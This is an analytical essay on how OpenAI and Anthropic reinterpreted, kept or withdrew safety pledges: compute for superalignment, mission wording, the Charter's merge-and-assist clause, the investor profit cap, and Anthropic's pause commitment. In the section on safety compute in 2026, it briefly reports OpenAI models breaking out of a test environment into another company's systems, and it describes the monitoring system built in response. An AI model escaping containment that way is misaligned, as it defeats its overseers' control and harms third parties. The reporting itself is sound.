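In the summer of 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. The company replied that in July 2023 it had committed "at least 20 percent" of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a "multi-year period". It said that it had always meant the compute for safety work "happening across our company", rather than for a single team, and that it was still upholding the commitment. Altman made the same point in a post on 1 August.

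The reply angered people who followed the company closely. One critic accused OpenAI of gaslighting, saying that everyone, including people close to the company, had understood the compute to be for the superalignment team. The critic later issued a correction, accepting that the 2023 post had promised compute for superintelligence alignment, not specifically for the team. The critic then argued that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge, because it had given the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would arrive.

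The correction seems right. OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it didn't invent that idea a year later to deflect criticism. But the post opened with a much simpler sentence, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that people would believe it.

However, the question of which team was meant has drawn attention away from a bigger change. In 2023 OpenAI promised compute for "superintelligence alignment", and in 2024 it described the same promise as being for "AI safety". The second category is far wider. It could take in filters that stop ChatGPT from helping with crimes and tests for bias, which are exactly the sort of work that OpenAI had set apart from superalignment in the original post. (In fairness, the senators had used the words "AI safety" in their question, so OpenAI may only have been repeating them.)

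The deadline became vaguer too, since "multi-year" could mean two years or ten. OpenAI now promised "at least" 20 percent, which was firmer wording, but this was easier to promise because so much more work counted towards it.

OpenAI also didn't correct the misunderstanding about what the 20 percent was a share of. The senators had asked about 20 percent of the company's computing resources, which most people would take to mean its resources at the time of asking. OpenAI answered with the words "had secured". Most readers would take the answer as a yes, though a careful reader could work out from the past tense that the company meant a fifth of what it had a year earlier.

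OpenAI's handling of this pledge counts as a reinterpretation under the labels used for other pledges. The company neither withdrew the promise nor admitted to missing it, and the original post is still on its website.

### The readings in numbers

The difference between the readings is easiest to see in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power that AI companies often use to describe the size of their data centres. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

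If the 2023 figure of 0.2 gigawatts is what OpenAI had "secured to date", the pledged fifth was 0.04 gigawatts. If OpenAI meant to keep that much capacity working on alignment for all four years, the commitment would have been 20 percent of its total in 2023, 6.7 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, because the total grew.

If OpenAI meant 5 percent a year, adding up to 20 over four years, it had to provide a quarter as much compute. That is 0.01 gigawatts, or about half a percent of its capacity in 2025. If it meant to provide most of the compute at the end, it had to provide even less in the early years. For this reading, the table uses 1 percent a year for three years, which would leave 17 percent for the fourth.

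| Reading of the pledge | Capacity owed in 2025 | Share of 2023 total | Share of 2024 total | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has, every year | 0.38 GW | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of 2023 capacity, in every year | 0.04 GW | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% of 2023 capacity, in every year | 0.01 GW | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% of 2023 capacity at first, the rest in the fourth year | 0.002 GW | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

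The top row shows the popular reading, that OpenAI pledged a fifth of all its compute. OpenAI's wording doesn't support this, because the pledge covered only compute "secured to date". But many people understood the pledge that way, and in 2025 that reading would have required 38 times as much compute as the 5 percent reading and 190 times as much as the reading that puts most of the compute at the end.

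This is a problem for the erosion argument's claim that a company can't reread "20 percent" as 10 percent. OpenAI never changed the number, and didn't need to, because the wording around it allowed for amounts that differed by far more than a factor of two.

These figures are rough. They use power as a stand-in for computing, but newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips would have done less than 2.1 percent of its calculations in 2025. OpenAI was also growing quickly, so it may have had less than 0.2 gigawatts in July 2023. On the other hand, "secured" may include chips on order. If OpenAI had already contracted for everything it ran in 2024, the base would be 0.6 gigawatts and a fifth of it would be 0.12 gigawatts, three times the figure in the table. Each year of the pledge also runs from July to July, so it doesn't match the calendar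 years used here.

A pledge of a fixed amount of compute shrinks as a share of a fast-growing company's total, and OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold in two years. A company that expected such growth could make a pledge that sounded large when announced but would be a small share of its compute by the time most of it came due. We don't know whether OpenAI planned it this way. It may have thought it would be reckless to promise a share of chips it didn't yet have.

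The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent could refer to OpenAI's capacity in 2023 or in 2024. If it refers to 2023, the team had 0.002 to 0.004 gigawatts, well short of the 0.01 gigawatts required under even the 5 percent reading of the pledge. If it refers to 2024, the team had 0.006 to 0.012 gigawatts, a range that includes 0.01. OpenAI could therefore have provided roughly what it pledged, on a reading that one of Kahn's sources thought possible. The oldest hardware would lower the true amount somewhat, and any alignment work on other teams would raise it.

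The four years end in July 2027. If the pledge was for a fixed total, equal to a fifth of one year's worth of 2023 capacity, OpenAI could have given superintelligence alignment nothing for the first three years and still deliver the whole amount in the last by setting aside 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of its 2025 capacity. So nobody can show yet that OpenAI has broken the pledge on those terms. If the pledge was for a fifth of its 2023 capacity in every year, the accounts of Kahn's sources strongly suggest that OpenAI missed the first year, unless other teams were doing a great deal of alignment work that the superalignment team didn't know about.

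### Safety compute in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its riskiest work, with a 20 percent figure that could be confused with the pledge. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said that it would not bill customers for this. The system was part of OpenAI's response to two events, which it set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Internal tests then suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

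Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explained that the 20 percent is extra computing on top of the model activity that OpenAI monitors, not a fifth of the company's compute, and that it varies a lot with the workload. Monitoring is compulsory when OpenAI trains its strongest models by trial and error or tests them with access to tools, and whenever it runs Astra. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents for a closer look.

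Monitoring must use less than about 17 percent of OpenAI's total compute, because even monitoring everything it ran would take only 20 units of compute for every 100 units of other work.

But the 2023 pledge has such a small base that monitoring could still use as much compute as it promised. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, or 0.19 gigawatts, was doing work that the new system covers. A 20 percent overhead on that is 0.038 gigawatts, and a fifth of the company's 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts. So one security measure, which OpenAI adopted for its own reasons after an embarrassing incident, might use about as much compute as the entire annual commitment on the most natural reading of the pledge.

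Compute spent monitoring a dangerous model clearly counts under the 2024 wording, since monitoring is AI safety work. Whether it counts under the 2023 wording is harder to judge. The superalignment plan included using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and OpenAI said it expected teams to scale such methods up to deployment. Using AI agents to watch a more capable model for signs of misbehaviour is similar. But OpenAI promised the compute for solving a research problem, and guarding its current models is closer to the existing safety work that it kept separate. A fair auditor might count the compute used to develop the monitors but not the compute used to run them.

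OpenAI's other measures that month are even harder to count toward the pledge. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Delaying a training run doesn't count, because leaving chips idle or giving them to another product does nothing for alignment research. OpenAI also ran smaller jobs to test its safeguards, which might count. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had "shifted resources towards safety". That may well be true, but without an amount it can't be compared with a pledge of 20 percent.

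OpenAI could probably report how much of its compute goes to alignment. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes researchers at the company having to apply to top executives for compute credits before they can start a project. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, responded to concerns about its priorities by saying that foundational research gets most of the compute. He could only know that if somebody at OpenAI tracks compute by purpose. Foundational research is not the same as alignment and may include very little of it, but OpenAI can presumably measure the compute used for alignment too.

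The credits also suggest that the process that frustrated the superalignment team in 2023 hasn't changed much. Researchers still have to ask executives for compute, and there is no published minimum for safety work.

### The same team's grant programme

Another numerical pledge from the superalignment team came much closer to being met. In December 2023, OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. Leike later reported that the programme had awarded just under $9.9 million to 50 of about 2,700 applicants.

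The same people made both promises within six months of each other, so differences in company culture can't explain why one went well and the other badly. The grant promise was clearer and easier to check, because it was stated in dollars and applicants knew when they should hear back. The recipients were also outside OpenAI, mostly at universities, and had no equity to lose by complaining. If OpenAI had announced $10 million and awarded $2 million, many disappointed academics would have noticed. Leike's total is still an insider's figure and counts awards rather than payments, but 50 people would know if their money had not arrived.

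This seems to support the visibility prediction, but cost could explain it just as well. For a company of OpenAI's size, $10 million is a very small sum, and Schmidt's involvement reduced OpenAI's share of it. The grants also took no chips away from product teams. The programme had only a few months in which to go wrong, whereas the compute pledge had to last through a boardroom crisis and the departure of both of its leaders. A better test would be a promise to give outsiders something OpenAI badly needed for itself, such as a block of its newest chips.

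### What kind of test this is

The 20 percent pledge doesn't show that specific promises are the first to be dropped, though people often cite it as proof, because it wasn't a specific, checkable promise. It had a number, but outsiders couldn't tell how much compute that number required in any given year or find out how much OpenAI provided. In the example with made-up costs and penalties, it is closest to the pledge that is precise but hidden, though it wasn't very precise.

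The case slightly supports the visibility prediction, which implies that a pledge nobody can check will get little protection. The team was short of compute for most of a year while nobody challenged the public statement, and the press learned of the shortage only when people were already leaving. Leike's complaint and the reports about compute then hurt the company's reputation with the safety researchers whom the pledge had helped it recruit, and senators wanted an explanation.

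OpenAI responded to that pressure by insisting that it was keeping its word, when it could have ignored the question or announced that its priorities had changed. It offered no figures, and the pressure faded anyway. Concern for its reputation was apparently enough to make OpenAI defend the pledge in public, but not enough to make it release the figures.

The erosion prediction fits this case less well than its supporters tend to assume, because it depends on pledges becoming harder to keep. As a share of OpenAI's capacity, this pledge was hardest to keep at the beginning and became easier every year. Kahn's sources described a shortfall in the first ten months, when a fifth of the 2023 chips was still a large share of the company's capacity and OpenAI also needed them to serve ChatGPT's users. By 2025 OpenAI could have kept the same chips on alignment for about 2 percent of its capacity,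 and it may have done so without telling anyone. But each chip may also have become more valuable as demand grew, so the falling share doesn't prove that OpenAI was giving up less.

OpenAI could easily have made this a proper test by converting the 20 percent into a fixed quantity of chip time, naming the kinds of research that counted, saying how much was due each year, and asking an auditor to confirm the total. It could still do most of that before July 2027. The auditor would need only the company's internal record of who used which chips, and could also use it to settle the argument about the first year.

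## OpenAI's mission statement and charter

OpenAI has repeatedly rewritten its mission statement, which, unlike its compute pledge, contains no number. The erosion prediction implies that OpenAI should have left the statement alone, since a sentence about benefiting humanity is easy to keep. During the same years, OpenAI made two firmer promises, one to help a safer rival and one to limit what its investors could earn. It publicly withdrew the limit, but it is much harder to tell what happened to the promise to help a rival.

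### Six wordings in nine tax returns

US nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, which asks them to describe their mission. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed one for each year from 2016 to 2024. Willison points out that the description has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (Beaty, 2024) reports that OpenAI first stated its goal to the authority when it applied for that exemption in 2016.

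| Tax years | Purpose | Safety | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018, 2019 | Same, without the words on sharing openly | Same | Same |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Same | Same |
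| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same |
| 2022, 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same as 2021, plus "safely" | Same |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Nothing | Nothing |

Gioino's list shows six wordings and therefore five changes, not the six she counts. OpenAI used the word "safely" only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, though she writes that it was in every return before the one for 2024. Before 2022 it wrote of "safe AI technology". So the statement referred to safety in some form from the start until OpenAI removed all mention of it in the return for 2024, along with the aim of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible.

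The tax years are a little misleading, because OpenAI signs each filing almost a year after the tax year ends. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023, the last to include "safely" and the line about financial return, is dated 13 November 2024. The 2024 form is dated 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the company agreed the terms of its conversion into a more ordinary for-profit business. OpenAI therefore described itself as unconstrained by financial return until the conversion, and dropped that description in its next filing.

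Not every edit weakened the statement. In its *Form 990* for 2020, OpenAI still wanted to help the world build safe AI. In the 2021 form it said it would build safe AI itself, and in the 2022 form it added the word "safely".

OpenAI first removed the words about openness from its mission statement. It had written only that it "wanted" to share its plans, but outsiders could have compared that wish with what it published. The signature on the 2018 return, which Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces, is dated November 2019. That year, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it was nervous about the effects of releasing it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls this "a misplaced worry". The deletion was hardly a secret change of course, since OpenAI had already warned in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published.

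### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

According to Gioino, OpenAI says that it "rephrased" its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This explanation has some merit, because the short sentence in the 2024 return had been in OpenAI's Charter since 2018. For about seven years the organisation had one mission on its website and a longer one in its tax returns, and in 2025 it made the two match.

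However, in the Charter the mission comes just before a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", which OpenAI didn't copy into the return. The same return still refers, among the year's achievements, to the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". Whoever shortened the mission may have forgotten to edit the rest of the form, or OpenAI may not have regarded the deletion as a change of policy.

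Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, was the first to notice that "safely" was gone. In The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, he called the deletion a significant shift and linked it to OpenAI's move towards profit. He also wrote that the changes signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products, which seems too strong given how long the short sentence had been on the website. His better argument is that if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Board members can still appeal to the benefit of humanity, but they can do so to support either delaying a product or releasing it.

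Ebrahim published in February 2026, about three months after OpenAI signed the tax return. The form was public, but a deletion doesn't hurt a company's reputation until somebody compares the old form with the new one.

### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, promised that the company would stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. Within about a year, that promise came under pressure, though nobody outside the company could have known.

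In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that gave Microsoft the power to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the episode in the New Yorker, and thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Their account relies heavily on Amodei, who now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

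The veto was consistent with the clause's wording. OpenAI had promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" the other project, which it could do by lending researchers or chips without merging. But the New Yorker's reporters call it the "merge-and-assist" clause, and a merger would be the most complete form of assistance. After the deal, a merger needed the consent of Microsoft, which had just paid for a share of OpenAI's future profits and would have had little reason to let it stop competing. OpenAI didn't change the Charter's public text, and readers learned about the veto almost seven years later.

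In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise of AI beyond human ability. Farrow and Marantz suggest that this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing. But Altman was writing about the whole field, and the clause applies only if a rival is closer to AGI than OpenAI and is "value-aligned", which OpenAI would judge for itself. OpenAI could always reply that it was ahead, or that the rival wasn't careful enough.

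In April 2026 Altman published five principles that do not include the promise. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a prediction rather than a commitment like the Charter's, and OpenAI could collaborate with a rival while still competing against it.

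In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't mention the Charter. OpenAI broke this promise on the day he made it if the five principles replaced the Charter, but not if the Charter is still in force.

OpenAI has not made clear whether the clause still applies. In June 2026 the Charter was still online, and OpenAI described it there as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. That same month, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five April principles as the guide to its work. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a repeal since then, but its tone has changed. In the Charter, it worried about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", whereas in November 2026 it listed progress, choice and protection against concentrated power among the benefits of competition.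 A company can believe both, since the Charter's warning was about the last stage before AGI. The clause remains in the Charter, but there is very little to suggest that OpenAI would act on it.

There is a reasonable argument for dropping the pledge. Euronews quotes Altman comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and saying the answer is to share the technology broadly so that "no one" has the ring. On that view, putting OpenAI's staff and chips behind a single leading project would be dangerous, even if the people running it meant well. Altman didn't make this argument in the April post.

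Willison (2026) reports that a related term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft appeared to lapse on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the principles. For years, the term had meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. It limited Microsoft and was not a pledge about OpenAI's own conduct. But like the Charter clause, it mattered little while AGI seemed decades away and could have become very expensive for one of the companies once they thought it was near.

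### The cap on investors' returns

When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited what investors could earn. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and could receive at most 100 times that amount, according to The Conversation. Profits above the caps were to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the cap as a safety measure, meant to keep the company from feeling driven to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

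The limit on investors' returns was a much clearer promise than the one about compute because it was a set multiple of the money invested. Outsiders couldn't see the payments, but the investors could, and OpenAI couldn't quietly raise the limit because new terms would need the investors' agreement.

The cap was also extremely high, at $100 billion on Microsoft's first $1 billion. Even in October 2024, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, that investment would have reached its cap only if it had entitled Microsoft to nearly two-thirds of the company. Later investors may have had lower caps, but quite possibly the cap never reduced anyone's returns before OpenAI removed it.

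By 2024, investors could imagine OpenAI making enough profit for the cap on their returns to matter. Late that year they gave the company $6.6 billion on the condition that it would become debt if the company didn't convert to a structure with uncapped shares.

OpenAI at first planned to spin the business out as an independent for-profit company. In May 2025 it scrapped that plan and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). In October 2025 the company settled the terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the new structure had no profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the new company, and Microsoft owns 27 percent.

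Critics think the nonprofit got a bad deal. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says investors received all the profits above their caps "in exchange for nothing". OpenAI replies that the Foundation is now among the best-resourced nonprofits in history. Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. In a simplified example with made-up caps that allowed investors a total of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive only what was left after investors had received that amount.

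| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better without the cap unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, so "nothing" is probably unfair. But OpenAI designed the cap for the case in which AGI makes its owners extremely rich, and in that case the nonprofit has given up most of the money.

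Similar doubts go back to 2019, when Holden Karnofsky, then on OpenAI's board, objected that the original conversion severely undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

### What each prediction expected

The cap is the best evidence so far for the erosion prediction. It was no burden when OpenAI was small, but it became a serious obstacle to raising money as the company grew. OpenAI couldn't interpret "100 times" more loosely, so it had to remove the limit. The compute pledge became less demanding as OpenAI grew, because a fixed amount of 2023 compute was a shrinking share of its total.

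The visibility prediction is right about how OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. Nobody has shown that OpenAI secretly paid an investor more than the cap allowed. It withdrew the promise after a long public argument and with two state governments watching, as one would expect of a company that knows a hidden breach would come out. But visibility didn't save the promise, because the investors OpenAI most needed to please wanted it gone. Two months after the agreement with the states, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI.

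The Charter clause is more like the compute pledge. In a private contract, OpenAI gave up some of its freedom to carry out the promise, and the public wording stayed up for years. Both predictions imply that a company would treat a promise this way if outsiders couldn't check it.

Neither prediction fits the mission statement well. The statement was vague and easy to keep, yet OpenAI changed it five times. Someone defending the erosion prediction could distinguish between its phrases. OpenAI cut the words on openness early and eventually cut the line on financial return, which had become embarrassing for a company with investors, but it kept the part that no conduct could clearly contradict. This explains some of the edits, but not why OpenAI added "safely", a very vague word, in 2022 and later removed it.

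A simpler explanation is that even vague wording can cause problems. A tax return goes to the government and an officer signs it. Just after the conversion, it would have been awkward for Altman to sign another one describing OpenAI as unconstrained by financial return. OpenAI could have left the old sentence on a website indefinitely. The edits also carried little risk, since hardly anyone reads old tax returns.

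### Could anyone show that OpenAI broke its mission?

Almost certainly, no one could show that OpenAI had broken its mission as currently worded, because no particular act would clearly contradict it. The OpenAI Foundation still uses this wording. If "all of humanity" meant literally everyone, leaving a single person worse off would count as failure, but nobody reads it that way. Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence and wrongful death. Even if the plaintiffs win and show that a product harmed people, OpenAI could still argue that its technology benefits humanity overall.

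The older wording was slightly easier to test. A court's finding that OpenAI had released a dangerous product would at least count against the claim that its AI "safely" benefits people. The line on financial return comes closest to a factual claim. When Altman signed the 2023 tax return in November 2024, OpenAI had recently accepted the $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it restructured for investors. It is hard to call such a company unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. OpenAI could answer, and might well satisfy a lawyer, that the phrase described the nonprofit, which owed investors nothing, and described its aim rather than its finances.

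Unlike most AI pledges, the mission has outside interpreters. The tax authority can review it, and the two attorneys general supervise charities in their states. OpenAI had to win their acceptance before it could restructure. The mission, though vague, therefore gave public officials some influence over the company, but they allowed it to drop its profit cap. The effect of the mission's wording is hard to separate from that of charity law, which would protect a nonprofit's assets whatever its mission said.

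The agreement with California also produced some more specific promises. One required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, a director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, argues that OpenAI has put profit ahead of its mission, but says that on control of the board it "met the minimum requirements", though not the intent. The critics could confirm the appointment from a date and a list of names, whereas their complaint about intent depends on how they interpret the agreement's purpose. The promise was also easy to keep, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

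## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its mission

Anthropic's written commitments fit the erosion prediction better than OpenAI's do. Anthropic has barely changed a vague statement about benefiting humanity in its founding documents, but in February 2026 it withdrew a much firmer promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its conduct since then fits the prediction less well. In November it announced that it had delayed training its next model so that it could work on safety, which is close to what it had stopped promising in February.

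### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it.

Anthropic tied its precautions to what a model could do. It would test models during training for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A model with that ability would belong at AI Safety Level 3, one level above the Claude models of the time. Anthropic would then need better protection against theft of the model and stronger barriers to misuse, and would have to wait if those weren't ready.

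Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's work on the subject, called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy.

| Anthropic's words | How specific they are | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | Fairly specific about the act, but "and/or" lets Anthropic choose the milder one, and there is no minimum length | They might notice a late release, but not a halted training run |
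| "of new models" | Clear, and it leaves existing models alone | Yes, once a model is on sale |
| "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" | Vague, because Anthropic judges its own ability | Only with access to the company |
| "the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL" | Fairly specific for level 3, but Anthropic had not yet written the procedures for level 4 | They could read the procedures, but depended on Anthropic's tests to know which level applied |

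The condition for a pause is much harder to check than the pause itself. Most people would recognise a pause if they could see one, but nobody outside Anthropic would see its managers decide that the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic could also avoid a pause either by finishing the safeguards in time or by asking less of them, and outsiders could tell which it had done only by comparing versions of the policy.

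Well before Anthropic changed its promise to pause, a critic on the web forum LessWrong called the presentation of its policy misleading because the policy didn't strictly require a pause. The critic also didn't expect the company to pause if its safeguards were insufficient.

### Changes to the requirements in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote the policy and summarized it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The 2023 sentence had compared the company's safeguards with a set of procedures. Because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic decides what is "acceptable". The main text still listed required safeguards, so the policy probably changed less in practice than the new summary suggests.

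Anthropic repeated the summary in March 2025 and again that May. That sentence stayed the same for 16 months, but during that time Anthropic changed two of the underlying requirements.

One promise was to define level 4 by the time Anthropic reached level 3. It reached level 3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. By then it had described some of the capabilities that would call for stricter safeguards, but it had not set out those safeguards in full, and the original deadline was no longer in the policy. Anthropic more or less kept the promise if "define" meant describing the dangerous capabilities, but not if it also meant saying what the company would do about them.

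The other change was to security, in version 2.2, which Anthropic put into effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Level 3 security is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against employees who already had access to the systems that process them.

This change can reasonably be defended, since trusted insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop and a company may prefer a standard it can meet to one it can't. But the timing matters because the promise to pause was conditional. If Anthropic could not have met the older standard in May 2025, the pause clause required it to delay Opus 4, and it avoided the delay by changing the standard. If it could have met the older standard, the change made no difference to the release. Outsiders could read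 both versions, but they had no way to find out whether Anthropic could have met the older one.

Opus 4 was still the best test of the pause promise. By Anthropic's account, the company put the safeguards for the next level in place before the release, and so did what the promise required under the terms then in force. We don't know whether it also met the 2023 terms.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

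Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, two years and five months after the first version. The company no longer promised to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. In an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", it kept a narrower promise that depends on its position relative to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

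Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gave Time magazine the main reason. He said it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promising to stop alone made little sense while competitors kept going.

This is a serious argument. Suppose four labs are roughly level and the most careful one stops for a year. The other three carry on, so dangerous models arrive at about the same time as they would have anyway, but from companies with weaker safeguards. The careful lab has no new model to study and loses revenue that funds its safety research. It probably also has less influence over regulation, because governments listen to whoever is building the most advanced systems. In this case, keeping the pledge to pause would have made the world slightly more dangerous.

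Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. A rule that requires a company to stop at a threshold works badly if tests can't show whether the company has reached it.

Anthropic had also always warned, as Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. On this view, it dropped the pledge under an exception it had already made public.

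Critics reply that a promise to pause is worth having only if the lab keeps it when pausing would hurt the lab. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, and everyone could foresee that a lab that paused would fall behind them. If Anthropic will delay only when it has a significant lead, it will delay only when it has relatively little to lose. In a close race, every lab can say that it would stop if it were further ahead, so none stops. Transformer, a publication about AI, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

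The critics also worry about the effect on other companies. The LessWrong critic had credited Anthropic's policy with helping to make such documents common, and GovAI says these frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If Amodei is right that rivals copy a lab's good practices, they may also follow when the lab abandons one. Several other labs have loosened their own frameworks.

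I think Kaplan's argument shows that an unconditional promise to pause, even if competitors did not, was probably a bad idea, but not that Anthropic learned something new about competition between 2023 and 2026. Instead, more capable models had come closer, and Anthropic would have given up far more by pausing. This is almost exactly the sequence the erosion prediction describes, and Kaplan's explanation is largely consistent with it.

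Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone could show that the condition had been met, as OpenAI may have done with its promise to assist a safer rival. The main difference is that Anthropic did it openly. It explained its thinking in a post announcing the new version, and its policy page still offers the earlier ones. This is slightly surprising, because a company could quietly ignore a pledge that outsiders can hardly check. Anthropic's employees may be the reason it didn't. Hundreds of them would know if it had trained a model it had promised not to train, and many had joined because of promises like this one.

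### What replaced it

Anthropic replaced the condition with two kinds of public document, the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, some of them ambitious research projects that Anthropic calls "moonshot R&D". Anthropic will grade its own progress on the goals and has said that it may miss them.

Outsiders know what the jailbreak-finding goal was and when it was due, and Anthropic says it met the goal early. They have to take Anthropic's word for the result, but they still know more about this goal than they ever knew about the pause condition.

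Anthropic therefore replaced a binding condition that outsiders could rarely test with nonbinding goals that they can test more often. This need not weaken Anthropic's incentive to keep its promises much. In the earlier made-up example, breaking a hidden pledge had an expected penalty of 4. If a public goal raises the chance that people record a miss to 0.9 but cuts the penalty to 5, because Anthropic had warned that it might miss, the expected penalty is 4.5. However, Anthropic gets a poor grade if it misses a roadmap goal, whereas the old policy required it to stop.

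A dispute in the autumn of 2026 illustrates how hard the old condition would have been to apply. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research too much, and in its August Risk Report it judged the risk from its models of 15 July to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data.

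If METR couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed a threshold, newspaper readers couldn't either. This supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity. It also suggests that a conditional pledge needs someone other than the company to decide whether its condition has been met, because the company has a strong interest in the answer.

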